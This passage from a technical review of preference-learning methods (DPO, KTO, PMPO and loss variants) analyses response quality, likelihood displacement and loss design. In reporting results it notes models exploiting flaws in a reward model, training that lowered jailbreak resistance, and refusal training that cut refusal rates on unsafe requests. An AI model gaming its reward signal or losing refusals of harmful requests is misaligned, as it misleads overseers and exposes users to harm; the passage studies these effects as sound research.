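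On Open Assistant 2, though, the imbalance remains, at 2.4 points against 0.5. It also appears in the matched-gap tests, where a better preferred response added about 2 points to the average of MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K, while a wider gap added 0.2 or 0.3. The benchmark therefore explains much of the size of the disagreement, but not all of it.

The remaining disagreement may come from the range of quality that each team covered. Geng and colleagues claimed that the quality of preferred responses stops mattering once it reaches the model's own level. The tier experiment is consistent with this if AlpacaEval is excluded. Going from the low tier to the high tier added 2.1 points to the average of the other four benchmarks, and going from high to best added only 0.8, although the second change was larger in reward score. The matched-gap comparisons mostly cover the lower part of the range, where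 quality should matter under both accounts. The low tier of Open Assistant 2, whose mean score of −7.01 is below anything preferred in the UltraFeedback tiers, reduced the model's IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

The AlpacaEval results fit this pattern less well. SFT on the best tier nearly tripled the starting model's score, so by an AlpacaEval judge's standards those responses must have been well above the model's own level. Yet going from the high tier to the best still added 5.6 points. Perhaps the plateau is higher for conversational quality than for mathematics or knowledge. The reward score of the starting model's own answers would help settle this, but Pan and colleagues did not publish it.

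Pan and colleagues' claim that the quality of preferred responses sets a "knowledge ceiling" is harder to defend. Their best tier of preferred responses took the starting model to 36.5 on AlpacaEval. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the same model reached 36.1 with preferred responses from Qwen 3B, which itself scores 17.8. The two studies used different evaluation settings and trained differently. Geng and colleagues normalised DPO for length, tuned the settings for each dataset and took the best of five runs for their headline result, while Pan and colleagues used one fixed recipe and averaged three runs. These differences could account for several points, but hardly for a score 18 points above the supposed ceiling.

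### Whether unseen answers can improve

A third theorem in Pan and colleagues' paper seems to rule out such a rise. Under this theorem, a step of DPO doesn't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the preference data, so weak data could never make strong answers more likely.

The proof assumes that training can adjust the log-probability of each response independently, but a language model computes all of them from the same parameters. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the tier experiment, prove much the same theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They then took one gradient step on a single pair. The probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, as the theorem predicts, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely. In the bold-section experiment,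 a more extreme case, the model learned to write about 81 sections from answers that had two or three.

According to the formula for DPO's optimum, a model can improve on the preferred responses even without such spillovers. Pan and colleagues note that when $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses are drawn from the reference model, the optimum is $\pi_w$, so the trained model can only match its preferred data. If the rejected responses come from a source worse than the reference model, the optimum changes. An invented prompt with three possible answers illustrates this.

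| | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferred responses | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Source of rejected responses | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ratio | 2.00 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The starting model is already better than both sources, but DPO still improves it because a good answer is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Pan and colleagues used, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, which gives the good answer a probability of 0.99. Their theorem therefore predicts the result that seems to contradict them, as long as good answers appear in the data at least occasionally.

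Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach the same ratio by another route. They prove that if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws, the score that preference learning recovers is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two sources. The absolute quality of either source drops out. They note that one can guarantee independence by using separate generators for good and bad answers, which is how Geng and colleagues made their pairs. The tiers came from ranking five responses to the same prompt, so there the choice of one response constrained the other.

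### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues also prove that weak pairs can improve a stronger model in logistic regression, where a classifier labels each point yes or no according to which side of a plane it lies on. The correct plane has direction $\theta^*$, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. For each random point $x$, training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label $y_c$ and lowers that of the worse teacher's label $y_r$.

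The update on one point is $(y_c-y_r)\,x$, which is zero wherever the teachers agree. Averaged over all points, it is proportional to the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's:

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Its component along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. Training begins by improving the student if

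$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. In a space with many dimensions, two random error directions are almost perpendicular to each other, so the right side is close to zero and the condition usually holds. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of teacher pairs to help.

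The theorem gives little indication of how much they help. In that example the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. If all the errors are perpendicular, stopping training at the best possible point raises the student's accuracy from 80.0% to about 80.2%. Training for much longer turns the student towards $v$, whose accuracy is only about 57%. This overshoot resembles the bold-section result, but the gain is far too small to explain a six-point gain on language benchmarks. Real teachers may do better than random ones, because two models from one family probably share many errors, and shared errors cancel in the difference.

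Errors that only the better teacher makes do not cancel. Qwen 3B is less resistant than Qwen 1.5B to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into harmful answers, averaging 57.6 against 71.1 on three tests. Training a model to prefer Qwen 3B's answers lowered its resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, while training on the Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that resistance fell because the preferred answers came from the less resistant model. That cannot be the only cause, since the preferred Llama model was more resistant than the rejected one, at 80.5 against 74.4, and the trained model's resistance still fell to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all these datasets share, offer little to learn about safety.

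### Filtering out weak preferred responses

Before either study, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) argued in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that a bad preferred response does more harm than a good rejected one. A model has many good ways to answer a prompt, so it can still answer well after losing a few, whereas reinforcing a poor answer takes probability from all the good ones. Before each epoch, their method has the model answer every prompt again and discards the pair if a reward model scores the new answer above the preferred response.

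They tested filtered DPO on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. When trained on a dataset that was half high and half low quality, it did as well as ordinary DPO trained only on high-quality data. In the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, they replaced three quarters of the responses with the starting model's own. GPT-4o then preferred the trained model to the starting model 62.8% of the time with filtering and 54.3% without. On the harmlessness part, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%.

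Many of the pairs that helped in Geng and colleagues' experiments would fail this filter. The results may still be compatible, because the filter probably changed the typical gap between paired responses as well as their quality. Each low-quality pair consisted of two samples from the model, with the better one preferred. In the high-quality data, the preferred response was the best of 16 samples and the rejected response was chosen at random from the other 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gap is about 1.1 standard deviations in the low-quality data and 1.9 in the high-quality data. Removing low-quality pairs from the mixture would have removed many of the narrow gaps, so the experiment does not show whether quality or the gap explains the result. Morimura and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not consider the rejected response.

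### Choosing the rejected response

Pan and colleagues report that Khaki and colleagues sampled several answers, preferred the best, and compared rejecting the worst with rejecting a random one of the rest. Performance was similar on several tasks, which agrees with the small effect of the rejected tier. This suggests that an extensive search for terrible answers is unnecessary, at least when the preferred response is already the best of several.

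The literature is less settled on the ideal gap. Pan and colleagues cite two studies that favour larger gaps (Khaki and colleagues; Gou and Nguyen) and two that favour moderate ones (Pattnaik and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues). A plateau would explain why some researchers gain from widening the gap and others gain nothing, but not why a very wide gap would be worse than a moderate one. Squeezing might explain that, since the model would almost never write many of the very bad answers. Yet in the UltraFeedback tiers, the widest gap gave the best AlpacaEval score.

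Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that neither contrast nor similarity is the right aim. If the preferred responses come from the reference model, they derive the distribution of rejected responses that would lead DPO to a chosen target policy $\pi^*$:

$$\pi_l(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

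Rejected responses should thus resemble what the model already writes, but with more of the answers that the target would give less often. The difference can be small. Suppose the starting model in the invented example above is the reference and the optimum for $\beta=1$ is the target. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal source of rejected responses gives the good, mediocre and bad answers with probabilities of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, compared with the model's own 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so good answers should appear among the rejected ones nearly as often as the model writes them.

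This holds for unlimited data. With two sources so alike, a trainer would need a very large number of pairs to detect the difference between them. Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed for learning depends on two factors, the margin between responses and how well the comparisons connect the different responses to one another. A wide gap may therefore be useful mainly because it lets a trainer learn more from a limited dataset. Won and colleagues confirmed their formula on small synthetic distributions whose sources matched its assumptions by design.

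Developers still choose pairs with wide quality gaps. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses to each prompt, scoring them from 1 to 10 with a judge model, and pairing the highest with the lowest. The recipe also drops pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning a preference for length. Pairing the best and worst of four responses raises both the quality of the preferred response and the gap, so a developer can use this method without deciding which of the two matters.

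The source of a rejected response may matter more than its score. In a final experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the best preferred responses and, for 10% of the prompts, mixed in rejected responses generated by the starting model. AlpacaEval rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than any from switching between tiers of rejected responses. GSM8K rose by 1.4 points and TruthfulQA fell by 1.9. With weaker preferred responses, the same change added no more than 2 points on AlpacaEval.

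## Experiments on the balance inside the preference loss

Researchers can also keep the same preference pairs and change the loss so that training weights the two responses differently. Most who have tried this wanted to stop likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred responses that often accompanies DPO. The evidence suggests that similarity between the two responses in a pair is a more likely cause than an excessive penalty on the rejected response, which many of these researchers blame. DPO weights both log-probabilities equally.

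### Whether rejected responses dominate DPO

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute displacement to the "dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss function". *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* had made a similar claim in 2024. The argument rests on the slopes with respect to raw probability introduced earlier. Writing $c$ for the multiplier that the two responses share,

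$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi(y_w)}=-\frac{c}{\pi(y_w)},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi(y_l)}=\frac{c}{\pi(y_l)}$$

so the rejected slope is $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ times as steep as the preferred one. With respect to the log-probabilities, the slopes are $-c$ and $c$. Suppose the preferred response keeps a probability of 0.4 while the rejected one becomes rarer.

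| Probability of rejected response | Slope ratio, raw probability | Slope ratio, log-probability | Raw probability lost when log-probability falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.0095 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 0.00095 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 1 | 0.000095 |

Training adjusts probabilities only through the model's parameters, so the chain rule multiplies the loss's slope with respect to probability by $\nabla_\theta\pi=\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, which cancels the factor $1/\pi$. *InfoPO* (2025) writes the gradient as $\nabla_\theta\pi/\pi$ and concludes that it becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. But that expression equals $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, and for a single token, the gradient with respect to its own logit never exceeds 1, however rare the token is.

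Rejected responses have more room to move. A preferred response with a probability of 0.4 can gain at most 0.92 in log-probability, but with $\beta=0.1$ the gap between the two responses must widen by about 20 before DPO's updates shrink much. Nearly all of that widening must come from the rejected response. Cho and colleagues similarly note that the loss can reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. This asymmetry matters for short, likely answers but explains less about long ones. The long answers Ren and Sutherland tracked had log-probabilities of about −90 after SFT, so they could have risen a long way, but they fell.

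A better explanation is that the two responses share parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. One small DPO step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\eta c\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx\eta c\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

If the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses have squared lengths of 1 and 4 and a dot product of 1.5, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.5 units and the rejected one's by 2.5. The gap widens and the loss improves, even though the loss weights the two gradients equally. The preferred response's log-probability falls whenever the dot product exceeds the squared length of its gradient, which can happen only if the gradients overlap and the rejected one is longer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues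 named this coupling gradient entanglement.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Early explanations for displacement included limited model capacity, large numbers of training examples, long responses and the preceding SFT. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that it happens even without most of these factors. They trained models to say whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt and one pair of one-token answers in each run. The models first went through one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

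| Model | Preferred / rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of "yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
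| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability lost by the preferred answer goes to answers that are as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could make it say "Yes". The results were similar without SFT and with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses.

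The squeezing effect cannot explain this, because the terms that cause squeezing cancel when both answers follow the same text. Changing the logits directly would then always raise the preferred token's probability. But a model computes its logits by comparing a hidden vector $h$, which represents the text so far, with a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way.

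In a simple invented example, all the token vectors lie on one line, with "Yes" at +1, the preferred token "No" at −1 and the rejected token "Never" at −2. Moving from "Never" towards "No" therefore also moves towards "Yes". A step of size 1 in that direction raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. If their probabilities start at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which favours the preferred token, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

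### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of a response, then compares the two sums:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l)-\|H(y_w)\|^2,\qquad H(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}h_{x,y_{<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden vector after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens. Like the condition on gradients above, the score is a dot product minus a squared length. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The derivation treats hidden vectors as parameters that training can change freely. It also replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets tested.

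To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

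CHES partly measures response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors were positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version of the score in the safety experiment that followed.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

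The experiment used two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred example. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one.

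DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training was meant to teach only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, which made the task resemble preferring "No" to "Never". Choosing the preferred answer at random in these cases gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not responsible.

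Razin and colleagues compared two ways to prevent the drop in refusal rates. Adding an SFT term, which directly reinforces the preferred response, prevented it. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

The filter mostly removed pairs with two answers of the same type, leaving pairs in which one answer refused and the other complied. This is probably why filtering did better. Two refusals share most of what makes them refusals, so the difference between them contains little of it. An SFT term reinforces one refusal, but DPO still penalises another like it. Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset. Training on human-labelled answers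 from a varied set of models caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals.

These results date from 2024 and come from two small models. Later work still treats similarity as an explanation, but finds that the size of the effect varies. Mouiche and Bahi trained four models on Anthropic-HH with DPO and found that the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 for Pythia-410M and 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B.

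Researchers have also looked for ways to keep the similar pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that these pairs can still provide useful local information, and looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. *ACPO* (2026) weakens the rejected term to counter displacement in models that also take images. Displacement remains an open problem, and *Suan* (2026), a study of safety training, calls it a structural artifact of direct methods.

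### Five changes to the loss

The simplest change is to add an SFT term to DPO. DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the preferred response's probability falls below its starting value. Bounded-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, limits the influence of the rejected response. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term by a constant. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) introduces SquaredPO, which changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model.

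In the table, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, and $\rho=e^{\Delta}$ is the corresponding ratio of probabilities.

| Method | Expression inside $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$ | Push on rejected response per unit of push on preferred |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l$ | 1 |
| DPO with SFT term | As DPO, with $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ added to the loss | 0.05 at the start if $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$ |
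| DPO-Positive | $\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,-\beta\Delta_w)$ | $1/(1+\lambda)$ while $\Delta_w<0$, otherwise 1 |
| Bounded-DPO | $\beta\Delta_w-\beta\log(\lambda\rho_l+1-\lambda)$ | $\lambda$ at the start, then shrinking as $\rho_l$ falls |
| DPO-Shift | $\beta\Delta_w-f\beta\Delta_l$ | $f$ |
| SquaredPO | $\beta\Delta_w/\rho_w-\beta\Delta_l/\rho_l$ | 1 at the start, then varies with both ratios |

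**SFT term and DPO-Positive.** With the settings in the table, the SFT term supplies about 95% of the push on the preferred response at the start, and its share grows as DPO's multiplier shrinks. To compare the methods, Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. DPO lowered the probability of both responses. Adding the SFT term moved the preferred response's probability towards 1 and the rejected one's towards 0, which took the model far from its reference. DPO-Positive made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with much smaller changes. In a toy task with four possible answers, however, DPO-Positive sometimes barely changed the preferred answer's probability, while answers outside the pair became more likely.

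*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes a different method with the same abbreviation, DPOP. That method penalises a third response, which the reference model produces by always choosing the most likely token. Squeezing tends to shift probability towards such tokens.

**Bounded-DPO** replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and reference values, so the penalty fades as that response becomes less likely. With $\lambda=0.5$, the relative push is 0.5 at the start, 0.09 once the response has fallen to a tenth of its starting probability and 0.01 at a hundredth. These values are exactly half the weights NPO would give with $\beta=1$. For a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the preferred response's probability stays above $1-\lambda$ times its starting value, so with $\lambda=0.5$ it can at most halve. In the 100-epoch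 run, the preferred response's probability rose while the rejected response's fell.

Cho and colleagues then tested all four losses on IFEval and GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO leads in every column, but by small amounts. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of nearly two points, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. Although the SFT term strongly affected likelihoods, the method that used it scored below DPO on GSM8K.

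DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected term by $f$, which changes the preferred response's step from $\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$ to $\|g_w\|^2-f\,g_w\cdot g_l$. Lowering $f$ increases this step only if the dot product of the gradients is positive. Yang and colleagues found a positive dot product in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs for Llama 3 8B after SFT. Lowering $f$ raised the likelihood of both responses but made the model rank fewer pairs correctly.

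When Yang and colleagues set $f$ to 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text. The formula suggests why such a small change could do this. In standard DPO, the expression inside $\sigma$ stays the same if both log-probabilities fall by $D$. With $f=1.05$, it rises by $0.05\beta D$, so the loss rewards making both responses unlikely. With $f$ below 1, the same fall increases the loss, which weakly discourages making both responses less likely.

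In these experiments, making preferred responses more likely did not reliably improve answer quality. With $f=0.95$, perplexity on preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. But on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o marks answers out of ten, Llama scored 6.44 at this setting and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Llama did best at $f=0.9$, with 6.74. At $f=0.5$, which favours the preferred response most, both models scored well below DPO, at 6.12 and 6.15.

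**SquaredPO.** DPO measures the distance between the policy and the reference with the KL divergence, one of a family of measures of the form $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(\rho_y)$, where $\rho_y$ is the policy's probability of response $y$ divided by the reference's. For KL, $f(t)=t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=0.37$. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss also solves a problem in which only responses in the dataset count towards this distance. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the solution gives every response in the dataset at most 0.37 times its reference probability. They therefore choose $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. They prove that $f$ must be lowest at 1 or above to rule out this kind of displacement, but not that this is sufficient.

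The resulting loss limits movement in both directions. The term $\Delta_w/\rho_w$ peaks when the preferred response reaches 2.7 times its starting probability, so raising the probability further does not lower the loss. If the probability falls instead, the push to raise it grows. The rejected response is at first penalized more strongly than under DPO, but the penalty almost stops once that response is rare. With $\beta=0.01$ and the preferred response unchanged, the penalty is about 6% of DPO's when the rejected response has fallen to 1/200 of its starting probability.

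Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. SquaredPO still lowered the probability of preferred responses, but by less than DPO did. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's output to the original model's.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline but hardly improved on the original model. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval (29.2 and 29.6) and MT-Bench (both 7.92). Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings, so tuning might help SquaredPO.

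### Comparing the remedies on one model

Mouiche and Bahi compared several losses on Pythia-410M with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Their method adds a gate that weakens the penalty on responses that are already unlikely, much like the weight in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. Cal-DPO, another variant, pulls the implicit rewards towards a fixed target. The figures are changes in log-probability since SFT.

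| Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

DPO-Shift barely helped here, although Yang and colleagues had found that it largely removed displacement. The earlier gradient example shows how both results are possible. With a squared length of 1 and a dot product of 1.5, the preferred response stops falling only when $f$ is below 0.67. Training also lasted five or six epochs instead of one. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, SFT on both responses before DPO, did not help the preferred response, which fell by 12.2.

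Every loss that kept the probability of the preferred response high also reduced the probability of the rejected one much less. Limiting how far both probabilities move may therefore matter as much as the balance between raising one and lowering the other. The evidence that this improves answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts.

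### Where falling likelihood is harmless

A fall in the preferred response's probability does no harm if equally good answers replace it. In the most extreme single-token case, Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained notably were other forms of "yes". Razin and colleagues suggest that this displacement is often harmless in general instruction tuning, because DPO has improved many models there. There is also little reason to keep a preferred response likely if it is worse than what the model would now write, as in Geng and colleagues' weak pairs.

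The length of training matters too. In the summarising experiment, preferred responses had already become less likely after one epoch of DPO, with no clear harm to the scores. Of the responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% continued to do so in each of the next three, while the model became much worse than the original. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.2%. This does not prove that displacement caused the loss of quality, since long training on a fixed dataset can damage a model in other ways.

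Short answers with opposite meanings, such as agreement and refusal, are the riskiest because a small change in wording can reverse the answer. For these answers, the refusal rate is a more useful measure than the likelihood of any particular refusal.

### Separate coefficients without pairs

A DPO pair ties each penalty to a reward. *KTO* removes the tie, because it uses single answers. With coefficients $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, and $\Delta(y)$ as in DPO, its loss is

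$$\mathcal L_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y)-\beta z_0\big)\big]&\text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta z_0-\beta\Delta(y)\big)\big]&\text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. Both pushes are strongest when $\Delta(y)=z_0$ and fade on either side. With $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, an undesirable answer whose log-probability has fallen by 20 receives 42% of its initial penalty, and one that has fallen by 50 receives 3%. This does not rule out displacement. If the learning rate is too high, desirable answers become less likely as well.

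The recommended rule is to keep the total weight on desirable answers, $\lambda_D n_D$, between 1 and 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones, $\lambda_U n_U$, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of examples. When the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers, they raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, so desirable answers still had a third more total weight than undesirable ones. The experiment shows that a model can learn from few desirable examples, but it doesn't show that their total weight can be small.

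Another test removed the pairing by training Mistral-7B on only one answer per prompt from Open Assistant, which left 28% of the data. The model's answers beat the dataset's own in 63% of comparisons, compared with 60% for DPO on full pairs. The 90% confidence intervals extend almost four points either side and overlap.

The researchers also varied $\lambda_D$, with $\lambda_U$ fixed at 1 and equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. They measured performance on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

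| $\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on both, and doubling either weight made results worse. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, stayed between 57.4 and 58.6 throughout. The researchers suggest that heavier penalties may suit tasks such as preventing toxic answers, where avoiding the worst outcome matters more.

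### Learning from rejected answers near a reference

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, made it possible to remove either side completely. Their method, PMPO, maximises

$$\mathcal J=\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

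Setting $\alpha$ to 1 uses only accepted answers, and setting it to 0 uses only rejected ones. The last term keeps the policy near the reference. Apart from a constant, it equals $\beta$ times the average log-probability the policy assigns to the reference model's answers, so it works like SFT on those answers, good and bad.

This is why rejected answers can be enough. Suppose half of the reference's answers are bad, $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=2$. The KL term reinforces good and bad answers with a weight of 1 each, and the penalty subtracts 1 from the bad ones. This leaves SFT on the good answers, although no one labelled any answer as good. With $\beta=1$, the weights are +0.5 for good answers and −0.5 for bad ones, which leaves a penalty on bad answers with no floor. With $\beta=4$, the weights are +2 and +1, and the model still gives bad answers a third of the time.

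Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2B. The model wrote four answers to each of 500,000 prompts, and a reward model's scores determined which two to accept and which two to reject. Training on accepted answers alone or rejected answers alone raised the reward, and training on both raised it fastest. Training on rejected answers alone worked only with a $\beta$ above about 1, while training on accepted answers alone worked at every value tested. Training on both also led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model soonest, after which GPT-4 rated its answers lower.

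The clearest gain from negative examples came when Abdolmaleki and colleagues used 140,000 recorded attempts to train a robot to stack objects. They labelled the actions in the first 40,000 as good or bad. Imitating all the recordings gave a reward of 24, and adding extra weight on good actions raised it only to 26. Imitation with penalties for bad actions gave 77, and combining all three gave 93. The researchers had designed the dataset to make the effect strong, with few good actions in the labelled part and many more examples in the rest for the policy to stay close to.

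By the same arithmetic, a model learns little from rejected answers unless the reference model already gives good answers reasonably often. If only 2.5% of the reference model's answers are good, the $\beta$ that exactly cancels the penalty on bad answers is 1.03, which leaves a weight of only 0.026 on the good ones.

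## Experiments with answers freshly sampled from the model

When a model trains on answers it has just written, rewarding the right ones should change it, on average, in the same way as penalising the wrong ones. Several teams have tested this by removing or weakening one of the two signals. Their results differ between starting models, and which setup performs best often depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem.

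### Training on one signal at a time

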